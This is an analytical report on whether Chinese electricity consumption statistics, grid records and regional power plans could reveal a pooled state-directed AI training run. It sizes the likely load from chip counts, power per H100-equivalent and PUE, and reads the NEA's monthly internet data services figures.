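# Electricity and grid data as evidence of concentrated AI training in China

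## What a pooled training effort is and how China measures electricity

A data centre that trains a large AI model can draw as much electricity as a big factory for weeks or months. Researchers who study how countries could enforce agreements on AI have therefore proposed electricity records as one way to find large, undeclared computing facilities. If the Chinese state gathered the country's AI chips for one large training project, could an outside analyst see the load in consumption statistics, in the grid operators' records, or in the power plans of the regions where China is concentrating its data centres?

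People ask whether electricity data can reveal AI training because a treaty limiting AI development is worth little if one party can train a model in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for such treaties and found power monitoring in five of them. It also notes that a computing facility's flat, continuous load resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine, a telephone exchange or a factory with a continuous process, and that the method depends on the utility opening its records. In China the utilities belong to the state whose conduct is in question, so outsiders rely mostly on what the authorities choose to publish.

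### Training runs, inference and pooling

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. The chips process a very large body of data in batches, and the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its LLaMA-3 405B model, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). The capacity of different makes of chip can be compared in H100-equivalents, each equal to the AI computing capacity of one H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW).

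In this report, a pooled training effort means a single state-directed AI training project that uses chips drawn from several companies or sites. A company training its own model on its own chips does not count, however large the run. Most of what Chinese officials call pooling does not count either. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform intended to "centrally pool" computing resources, but the platform is a marketplace with over 200 service providers and more than 10,000 enterprise users, who bring their own separate jobs. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a long-term plan for people to buy processing power much as they buy electricity, which also falls outside the definition. The arrangements around Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory, come closer.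 According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the government has used the lab to bring partners together and pool resources for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

The chips in a pooled effort need not share a building. In an October 2026 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, cited tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises the article. The figure comes from Liu's own account of the tests and may not hold for a run on hundreds of thousands of chips. If it did, a pooled effort could appear in electricity records as several medium-sized loads in different provinces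 rather than one large load.

### Why training draws steady power

An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so its total power draw changes slowly, over minutes or hours. Training is a single job. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power draw of training clusters, explains that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips compute in lockstep and then stop together to exchange results. Training does not depend on customer demand, so it need not slow down at night or at weekends, and the chips are expensive enough that their owner wants them busy.

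Mughees and colleagues describe the resulting load as large, industrial and relatively firm at hourly resolution, with the chips at or near their rated power and utilisation often close to 80 percent. They describe inference load as following its users, with daily and weekly cycles and bursts around events. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes the start of a training run, when the load ramps up steeply to a level that it then roughly holds.

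The load looks steady only in slower records. It can drop sharply and recover within a single second, because all the chips pause at once when they synchronise or save their progress. Mughees and colleagues put the low point at 20 to 25 percent of full power, and *EasyRider* reports that large clusters shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second. Hourly readings average these dips into a flat line, so an analyst needs a very fast meter to see this much more distinctive pattern.

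### Load, consumption and PUE

Load is the power being drawn at a given moment, in kilowatts, megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Consumption is load added up over time, in kilowatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh). A 31-day month has 744 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW consumes 744 gigawatt-hours, or 0.744 TWh. Dividing that month's consumption in TWh by 0.744 gives the average load in GW. Chinese records give figures in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, which many readers misread.

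| Quantity | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1 GW for a 30-day month | 0.720 TWh |
| 1 GW for a 31-day month | 0.744 TWh |
| 1 GW for a 365-day year | 8.76 TWh |
| 1 万千瓦 (ten thousand kilowatts) | 10 MW |
| 1 亿千瓦时 (a hundred million kilowatt-hours) | 0.1 TWh |

A consumption total does not show how load varies over time. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), the city consumed 208.9 TWh in 2025, which works out to an average load of just under 24 GW. Its summer peak, however, was 42.16 GW, and the widest gap between peak and trough was 17.15 GW. A 1 GW training run would add roughly 1 GW at both peak and trough, so an analyst with load data could notice it most easily when other demand is lowest, because its share of the total would be largest then.

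Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference, or overhead. At a PUE of 1.25, 100 MW of computing equipment needs 125 MW from the grid. Yuan (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, reports that China's average had fallen to 1.48 by the end of a three-year government plan announced in 2021, and that the government then set a goal of 1.25 for large data centres by 2025. The overhead as a share of the facility's total power is 1 − 1/PUE, or 32 percent at 1.48 and 20 percent at 1.25. A large new AI site is presumably nearer the goal than the old average. A press report that gives a site's "power" can mislead if it doesn't state whether the number covers the computing equipment or the whole facility, since the two can differ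 by a third or more.

### Who runs the grid and who counts the electricity

Three state-owned companies build and operate China's transmission networks, each in its own territory, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). State Grid is by far the largest, covering 26 provincial-level regions, about 88 percent of the country's land area and more than 1.1 billion people, according to Fortune's *State Grid* profile. China Southern Power Grid covers Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Inner Mongolia Power serves western Inner Mongolia, while a State Grid subsidiary serves the east. An older official list, the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *电网企业名单*, also names more than a dozen small local grid companies. A search confined to State Grid's data would therefore miss western Inner Mongolia, which is an important region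 for data centres.

These companies hold the meters and the dispatch records, which are the data on generation, line flows and load that they use to balance supply and demand. They report some of this data to the government. *电力企业信息报送规定*, a set of rules on reporting by power companies, requires generators, grid companies and dispatch centres to send information to the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning ministry), the National Energy Administration (NEA) and the provincial authorities. The NEA's own survey, *能源行业监测统计调查制度* (2018), also required State Grid and China Southern Power Grid to file regular forms, some of them on dispatch. Inner Mongolia Power was not on the survey's list of respondents, but the general reporting rules apply to all power companies.

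The National Energy Administration (NEA), the government body in charge of energy, publishes national electricity consumption figures each month. A typical release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), gives the national total and breaks it down into agriculture, industry, services and households, plus a few sub-sectors of current interest. It has no figures for individual provinces, companies or sites.

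The China Electricity Council is the power industry's association. Its officials explain the NEA's numbers to the press, and it publishes forecasts. In its annual report of July 2026, it forecast that consumption would grow by 5 to 6 percent that year. The Council also supplies data to other agencies. The National Bureau of Statistics (2024) told a member of the public that its rural electricity figures have come from the Council since 2021. Two official series that agree may therefore come from the same source, in which case one does not independently confirm the other.

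Provincial statistics bureaus run the energy surveys of larger industrial and commercial firms in their territory, and each province compiles an energy balance, a yearly account of the energy it produced, brought in and used. The National Bureau of Statistics checks the balances, as its *能源统计调查制度主要内容* sets out.

The agencies' series differ in coverage, so comparing them can suggest a load that does not exist. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) put electricity generation in 2025 at 9,715.9 TWh, while the NEA put consumption at 10,368.2 TWh. The gap of about 652 TWh equals more than 74 GW running all year, enough to power an enormous number of chips, but it is not evidence of hidden computing. The generation series counts only industrial enterprises above a size threshold, whereas the consumption series aims to cover all users.

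In February 2022, Beijing launched East Data, West Computing, a government programme that designates eight regions as national computing hubs and plans ten data-centre clusters within them (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). It directs work that can tolerate delay to the west of the country, where land and renewable power are plentiful, and leaves time-sensitive services near the eastern cities.

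### The national total

China consumed 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than the year before. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) breaks down the NEA's figure: industry and construction used 6,636.6 TWh, services 1,994.2 TWh, households 1,588.0 TWh and agriculture 149.4 TWh.

Spread evenly over the year, the total is an average load of about 1,180 GW. A pooled training effort drawing 1 GW all year would consume 8.76 TWh, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. The 5 percent annual increase alone is about 494 TWh, equivalent to 56 GW of new constant load. Air conditioning in one hot month can change the national figure by far more than a training run of this size. Finding such a run requires data on smaller units, such as a sector, a province or a single substation.

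### Three questions for any claim

A claim that Chinese electricity data show a pooled training effort has three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is there a large new load?
2. Is it AI training?
3. Does it serve one directed project?

Consumption statistics and local power plans can help show whether a load exists and sometimes how large it is, but they reveal almost nothing about what the machines are doing. To find that out, an analyst needs to see how the load changes over short intervals, which monthly totals don't show. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), for example, develops a detector that looks for the rhythm of training in power-meter readings, and it has to allow for other loads that resemble training.

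Electricity data can hardly show whether several sites serve one project, because two data centres that run separate models for separate owners can draw exactly the same power as two that share one training run. Contracts, chip deliveries, network links and staff would show the difference, and electricity data can at most indicate where to look for them. Published claims tend to move from a gigawatt of power to a data centre, then to a state company that owns it, and then to a secret national project, but each step needs further evidence.

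### The rival explanation

The obvious alternative is ordinary commercial growth. Chinese companies are building data centres very quickly because they expect customers. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian article on a computing conference in Hunan, reports that China has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and cites a forecast that inference will make up 85 percent of the country's AI computing capacity by 2030. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the telecoms operator China Mobile is deploying gigawatt-scale data-centre parks. The growth already shows in official figures. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that electricity use by internet data services, a category that includes many but not all data centres,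 rose 34.7 percent in the year to October 2026.

State involvement does not show whether data centres are being pooled for one training effort. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a draft plan to join the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028, with state companies operating most of it. Such a network could serve thousands of paying customers, one project, or both at different times, and its electricity demand would be large in every case.

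What counts, then, is how much better a pooled effort explains an observation than commercial growth does. In the notation of probability, with E for the observation:

$$\frac{P(\text{pooled}\mid E)}{P(\text{commercial}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{pooled})}{P(\text{commercial})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{pooled})}{P(E\mid \text{commercial})}$$

How far a new load should shift an analyst's view depends on the ratio between its probability with a pooled effort and its probability without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a new gigawatt load at a computing hub had a 90 percent chance of appearing if a pooled effort were under way and an 80 percent chance if not. Seeing it would multiply the odds of a pooled effort by only 1.125, so an analyst who thought such an effort unlikely should still think so. A simultaneous jump in load at sites with different owners, followed by months of flat demand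 at all of them, would be much harder to explain as ordinary business.

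## Working out how much power a pooled training run would draw

Before searching for a large new load, an analyst needs to know roughly how large it would be. The load of a data centre is the product of four numbers:

$$L = N \times p \times \text{PUE} \times u$$

Here $L$ is the average load of the whole facility, $N$ is the number of chips, and $p$ is the power per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding server and network. PUE accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Average utilisation, $u$, is the facility's average power draw as a fraction of its maximum.

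Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example.

1. The chip alone has a rated power of 700 watts. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the multiplier for the rest of the server, the network switches and the storage is 1.82. That makes $p$ about 1.27 kilowatts (kW), and 100,000 chips need 127 MW of computing power, usually called IT power. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for the same number of chips is very close.
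2. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility can draw up to 153 MW. This is a little over twice the rated power of the chips alone, which fits the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *FAQ*.
3. Idle time and maintenance reduce the average. Epoch AI puts typical consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity across the AI data centres it follows. A training run should sit at the top of that range or above it. At 80 percent, the average load is 122 MW.

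Setting $u$ to 1 gives the highest load the facility could sustain, which is the safer number for judging whether the load would be visible.

### Power per H100-equivalent

China's largest AI sites use many different chips, so it helps to count in H100-equivalents. The term $p$ is then the power needed to supply one H100's worth of computing, and it depends heavily on the chip.

The best starting point for a Chinese site is *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres. VNET is a Chinese data-centre operator with a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power supporting 123,000 H100-equivalents, and that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. This is about 1.8 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent.

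This number is an estimate, not a meter reading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers identify cooling units in satellite images, use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and calculate the IT power from that. When they don't know how many chips a site holds, they divide the IT power by the power needs of the presumed chip. Misjudging the cooling at Ulanqab would make the 221 MW and the 123,000 wrong in the same proportion, leaving the ratio at 1.8 kW, but misjudging the type of chip would make the ratio itself wrong.

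The estimate of 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent can be checked against CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 of its 910C chips. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that the system draws about 559 kW at peak and runs at about 300 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic (a petaFLOPS is $10^{15}$ operations per second). An H100 runs at 0.99 petaFLOPS in the same format, so the system matches about 303 H100s and draws 1.85 kW per H100-equivalent. The agreement suggests that 1.8 kW is about right for the 910C, though it can't confirm that the chips at Ulanqab are 910Cs.

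Other sites differ in how much power they need per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's own campus near Hohhot, or 2.1 kW each, with some older 910B chips included. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates 169 MW for only 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 5.3 kW each. Epoch thinks that site uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia made slower to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) works out at 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent for Google's own chips.

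Current Nvidia systems use even less power for the same computing capacity. Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix's draw at nearly four times that of Nvidia's GB200 system, which implies about 145 kW for a rack of 72 B200 chips. Epoch AI puts the B200 at about three times the speed of a 910C. The rack is therefore equivalent to around 170 H100s and draws roughly 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, less than half the figure for Huawei's system.

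| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | Facility load for 500,000 H100-equivalents at PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | about 0.85 kW | 0.5 GW |
| Google chips at Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 0.7 GW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 kW | 0.8 GW |
| Huawei 910C (Ulanqab) | 1.8 kW | 1.1 GW |
| Huawei 910B and 910C (Horinger) | 2.1 kW | 1.3 GW |
| Nvidia H20 (Zhangbei) | 5.3 kW | 3.2 GW |

Export controls make a Chinese training effort easier to see in electricity data. They keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. An Epoch AI study of Huawei's prospects finds that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, and the extra chips and the optical links between them need power. A project that had to rely on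 Huawei's Ascend chips would draw about twice as much power as one doing the same work on Nvidia's GB200s.

### From chips to computation

People usually describe the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. That total is also a product of four numbers:

$$C = N \times r \times f \times t$$

$N$ is again the number of chips, $r$ is the peak speed of one chip, $f$ is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ is its length in seconds. For 500,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 percent of peak:

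$$500{,}000 \times 9.9\times10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 1.5\times10^{27}$$

The peak speed here is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch defines the H100-equivalent by the 8-bit speed. Epoch believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. With the 8-bit peak and the same 35 percent, the run would perform about $3\times10^{27}$ operations. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two solely because of the number format assumed.

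$f$ and $u$ measure different things. A chip working at 35 percent of its peak speed may draw close to its full power, because much of its time and energy goes into moving data. In that case, multiplying the load by 0.35 would give only about a third of the run's true power draw.

A lower $f$ lengthens the run without shrinking the load much. Epoch considers the software for Huawei's chips years behind Nvidia's and expects the chips to deliver less of their rated speed. It reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. If a pooled effort reached only 25 percent of peak, the same $1.5\times10^{27}$ operations would take 140 days instead of 100. At full draw, electricity use would rise from 2.6 to 3.6 TWh.

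### Three sizes

The table applies both formulas to three sizes of effort, using the Ulanqab figure of 1.8 kW and a PUE of 1.2. The yearly figures assume full power draw all year, and the last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 35 percent of peak.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility load, full draw | Facility load, 80% utilisation | Consumption in a year | Share of China's 2025 consumption | Operations in 100 days |
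|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.18 GW | 0.22 GW | 0.17 GW | 1.9 TWh | 0.02% | $3\times10^{26}$ |
| 500,000 | 0.90 GW | 1.08 GW | 0.86 GW | 9.4 TWh | 0.09% | $1.5\times10^{27}$ |
| 2 million | 3.6 GW | 4.3 GW | 3.4 GW | 38 TWh | 0.36% | $6\times10^{27}$ |

These figures are uncertain because the inputs vary. Epoch's default PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, and Horinger needs 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent while Ulanqab needs 1.8 kW. For the middle case of half a million H100-equivalents on Huawei chips, the low end of every term (1.8 kW, a PUE of 1.2 and 60 percent utilisation) gives about 0.65 GW, and the high end (2.1 kW, a PUE of 1.4 and full draw) gives about 1.5 GW. An analyst looking for that much compute should therefore treat any draw in that range as a possible match.

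Estimating power from a building rather than from a number of chips adds another source of error. Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Ulanqab campus, that gives a range of about 160 to 310 MW.

The smallest of the three cases has about six times as many H100-equivalents as Meta used for LLaMA-3 405B, and the middle case has about thirty times as many. A more recent comparison is Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips needed as much power as 910Cs, the cluster would have drawn less than 90 MW, under half of the smallest case.

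The middle case would draw power comparable to the largest sites anywhere. Epoch's 99 AI data centres range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW and total about 20.4 GW of facility capacity. But the middle case has less than half the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Colossus 2 is the largest site in the world and Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

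By these estimates, no site in China has close to half a million H100-equivalents. Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000, so pooling all three would supply less than half of what the middle case needs. Ulanqab alone may reach 388,000 by late 2027 if Epoch's projection holds.

No single site matches the largest case, whose 4.3 GW equals about a fifth of the combined capacity of the 99 data centres in Epoch's collection. When Epoch introduced its database of large sites in late 2025, the 13 large American data centres it covered held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total. A 4.3 GW training run in China would almost certainly have to be spread across many sites.

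### What China's chip supply allows

A training effort can't use more chips than China can obtain, however much power the country has, so an estimate of the chip stock sets an upper limit on the power the effort could draw.

The estimates differ, partly because they count different things. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's access at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. About 1 million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Their power use would not appear in Chinese electricity records, which leaves the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s.

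In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million by adding up the work that Chinese companies need their chips to do. A colleague of its author had counted chips and reached 2.7 million, including rented foreign capacity. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the author admits that the 2.8 million figure involves a good deal of guesswork.

Chinese figures lead to a similar estimate once they are converted to the same unit. A conference report from 24 Chasa puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS). The report doesn't name the number format. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and cites a forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year. The 146 percent growth implies about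 1,050 for September 2025, which fits that series reasonably well, so the 2026 figure is probably 16-bit too. If so, it equals about 2.6 million H100s.

If China has 3.6 million H100-equivalents, near the top of this range, running all of them at full draw, at 1.8 kW each and a PUE of 1.2, would take about 7.8 GW, or about two-thirds of one percent of the country's average load. The real figure depends on how many are H20s and how many are more efficient Nvidia chips, but no plausible mix would make AI computing a large part of national consumption in 2026. The middle case for a pooled effort would need about a seventh of this stock. An effort of 2 million H100-equivalents would need more than half, and Chinese companies would notice the loss of so many chips long before an analyst found the effort in electricity data.

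New chip production limits how quickly a new load can appear. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to the 805,000 estimated by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. At the Ulanqab ratio, running them all would add about 1.9 GW. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so total domestic output is somewhat higher.

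Not all of Huawei's output suits training. Half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which have slower memory and are designed for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. Each is equivalent to about half an H100. Subtracting them leaves chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, so the middle case would use almost all the rest of Huawei's annual output. A determined state could do this, but it would leave Huawei's other customers very short of chips.

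The bottleneck for domestic chips is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in a leading AI chip. Chinese firms built up a large stock of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made memory. At the Ulanqab ratio, Huawei would need more than two years of production at its 2026 rate to make enough chips to draw 4 GW, so anyone who attributes that much new load to a single year's domestic chips needs to explain where the chips came from.

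Smuggling makes this limit much less firm. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. With a range this wide, chip counts alone can't rule out half a million H100-equivalents at an unidentified site, which is one reason to look at electricity as well.

Because chips are scarce, a site's planned power is also a poor guide to its present load. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that will eventually draw gigawatt-scale power. The chips are for inference, and delivery depends on how many Huawei can make. At about half an H100 each, 160,000 would equal only about 80,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware notes of another Chinese project that the country can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster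 than it can produce the chips to fill it.

### If chips become twice as efficient

Doubling efficiency halves $p$ to 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent without changing the number of operations. The middle case would then draw 0.54 GW and use 4.7 TWh in a year, or less than 0.05 percent of China's 2025 consumption. The smallest case would fall to about 110 MW, within the range of an ordinary large data centre.

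In China, the number of chips is a tighter limit on developers than electricity, so better efficiency should mostly lower demand for electricity. If chips needed half the power for the same computation, a developer with a plentiful supply might well buy twice as many, keeping its power use the same and doubling its computation.

Epoch projects that computing capacity at Google's Omaha site will rise from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while IT power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. The site-wide average would therefore fall from 1.2 to 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, half a million H100-equivalents would need only about 0.26 GW. Nvidia claims that its newest generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one.

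Huawei's chips may not become much more efficient within the next two years. Epoch's projection for Horinger includes a building that should open in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW. That is about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, twice the Ulanqab figure. This is weak evidence, because the projection depends on assumptions about which chips will arrive and how full the racks will be. Imported chips are more likely to reduce the power a pooled run needs. The Institute for Progress expects American designs to supply about 65 percent of the computing available to China in 2027, and a pooled effort that got the best of them would be much harder to detect in electricity data.

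The type of chip matters just as much when an analyst estimates computing capacity from a measured load. Suppose a substation beside a new data centre shows a steady 300 MW. With the chips at full draw and a PUE of 1.2, that load could support about 47,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H20s, 140,000 if they are Ascend 910Cs or 290,000 if they are GB200s. The calculation also assumes that the chips are new to the site, because a training effort that took over machines already in use might add almost nothing to the load.

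## Reading the published consumption statistics

Outside analysts can't read the meter at a data centre's substation, so they usually start with published statistics, which range from the national total to figures for a single city. A large new site would show up more clearly in more detailed figures, but those are published less regularly. The test case is the training effort sized above, whose half a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1.1 GW.

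| Figure | Publisher | How often | Delay | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total, by broad sector | NEA | Monthly, with January and February combined | Two to three and a half weeks | Provinces, companies and sites |
| Internet data services | NEA, in the same releases | Monthly | The same | A definition, and more than half of data-centre consumption |
| All computing centres | NEA | Yearly, starting with 2025 | About five months | Monthly figures and individual sites |
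| Provincial totals | Provincial authorities | Varies by province | Up to several months | Usually any separate line for data centres |
| Computing centres in one province or city | Grid companies and state media | Irregularly | Weeks | A common definition and most of the country |

### The national total

The NEA released its June 2026 figures on 15 July, according to etnet's *《神州能源》內地6月全社會用電量同比增3.7%，互聯網數據服務用電量增超四成* (2026), and its October figures on 23 November. It publishes January and February as one number, presumably because the Lunar New Year holiday moves between them. The 2026 number came out on 17 March, according to Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.1 pct in Jan-Feb period* (2026). A site that started on 1 January would have run for more than ten weeks before these figures could include its consumption.

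China consumed 870.9 TWh of electricity in October 2026, 1.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to World Journal's *中國10月全社會用電量 同比增長1.6%* (2026). A 1.1 GW site running all month would use 0.82 TWh. That would add just under 0.1 of a percentage point to national growth, the smallest change visible in the NEA's rounded figures.

Weather changes the total by far more than one 1.1 GW site does. National consumption grew 10.4 percent in October 2025, when unusual heat in eastern and central China kept air conditioners running. October 2026 had no such heat, and household consumption fell by 6.4 percent. That drop was about 7.4 TWh, or 10 GW averaged over the month, as much as nine of these sites would use.

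Weather also complicates the growth figures for other months. Xinhua's *China's power use sees strong growth in July* (2025) attributes that month's 8.6 percent growth partly to heat waves. Growth was only 1.7 percent a year later, which Mysteel's *NEA* (2026) attributes to the comparison with that hot July. In September 2026 it was 1.2 percent, after a typhoon and other extreme weather reduced the need for cooling.

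### Internet data services

The same monthly releases contain a much more useful number, the electricity used by internet data services. The NEA doesn't always give it in full. For January and February 2026 it gave only the growth rate, 46.2 percent, according to gmt8press' *National Energy Administration* (2026). Readers can calculate the amount from the next release. China Review News Agency's *中國3月份全社會用電量同比增長3.5%* reports 8.0 TWh for March and 22.9 TWh for the first quarter, which leaves 14.9 TWh for the first two months.

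The same subtraction gives about 10.2 TWh for August. ITHome reports 79.3 TWh for January to September and 9.8 TWh for September alone. Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026) gives 49.4 TWh for the first half, and China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives 9.9 TWh for July.

Each 2025 amount in the table is the 2026 amount divided by one plus its growth rate, and each load is consumption divided by the hours in the period.

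| Period | 2025, TWh (calculated) | 2026, TWh | Growth | Average load 2025, GW | Average load 2026, GW | 2026 figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 10.2 | 14.9 | 46.2% | 7.2 | 10.5 | gmt8press, amount by subtraction |
| March | 5.7 | 8.0 | 40.1% | 7.7 | 10.8 | China Review News Agency |
| April | 5.7 | 8.2 | 42.8% | 8.0 | 11.4 | etnet |
| May | 6.2 | 9.0 | 45.4% | 8.3 | 12.1 | gmt8press |
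| June | 6.4 | 9.1 | 41.4% | 8.9 | 12.6 | etnet |
| July | 7.1 | 9.9 | 40.1% | 9.5 | 13.3 | China Daily |
| August | 7.4 | 10.2 | about 38% | 9.9 | 13.7 | Subtraction |
| September | 7.2 | 9.8 | 35.4% | 10.1 | 13.6 | ITHome |
| October | 7.3 | 9.9 | 34.7% | 9.9 | 13.3 | World Journal |
| January–October | 63.4 | 89.2 | 40.8% | 8.7 | 12.2 | ITHome |

The NEA rounds these amounts to the nearest 0.1 TWh, which is equivalent to a constant load of about 135 MW over a month. The smallest of the three efforts sized earlier, at 0.22 GW, would change the published figure by only 0.1 or 0.2 TWh.

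The average load was 13.3 GW in October 2026, up from 9.9 GW a year earlier. Ordinary growth thus added about 3.4 GW in a year, so a 1.1 GW site equals roughly four months of growth. The percentage growth rate fell during 2026, mainly because the base was getting larger, while the absolute increase stayed between 3.1 and 3.8 GW all year.

Known chips could explain an increase of this size without any hidden project. China's AI computing capacity grew by about 1,540 exaFLOPS in the year to September 2026, according to the conference figures cited earlier. That equals about 1.55 million H100s, which would draw 3.4 GW at 1.8 kW each and a PUE of 1.2. The match is partly coincidental, because some of those chips sit idle or fall outside the series, and the series also includes ordinary servers.

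Fast growth also makes the data services sector look larger than it is. *China's AI push is complicated by the demands* (Cuello Franco, 2026) compares the sector's 45 percent growth in electricity use with 6.9 percent for the whole country. But data services added only about 15 TWh in the first half of the year, or 0.3 percentage points of the 5.3 percent national growth. Vehicle charging added about twice as much.

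### The data centres outside the series

In May 2026 the NEA reported that all of China's computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 percent of national consumption (Liao 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*). This is an average load of 19.4 GW. The total is far higher than the monthly series, which implies only about 63 TWh for the first ten months of 2025.

According to etnet's *《神州能源》去年全社會用電量首超10萬億千瓦時，增速放緩至5%* (2026), the NEA's full-year release for 2025 gives 17 percent growth for information transmission, software and IT services as a whole, but no figure for internet data services. If the load in November and December 2025 stayed at October's level, the internet data services series would reach about 78 TWh for the year. That would leave some 92 TWh of computing centre consumption, an average load of 10.5 GW, outside the series.

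None of the releases defines internet data services. China's national industry classification, GB/T 4754, has a class of the same name that covers cloud computing, cloud storage and large-scale data processing over the internet. The 170 TWh figure appears to cover much more. A Hong Kong newspaper's account of the NEA report behind the figure, am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026), explains "computing power" as data centres and server systems, without limiting it to any industry.

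The gap most likely arises because grid companies classify a customer by its main business. A telecoms operator's data centre would then fall under telecommunications, a bank's under finance, and a university's under education. Facilities that rent out server space may fall under a separate class for data storage and processing.

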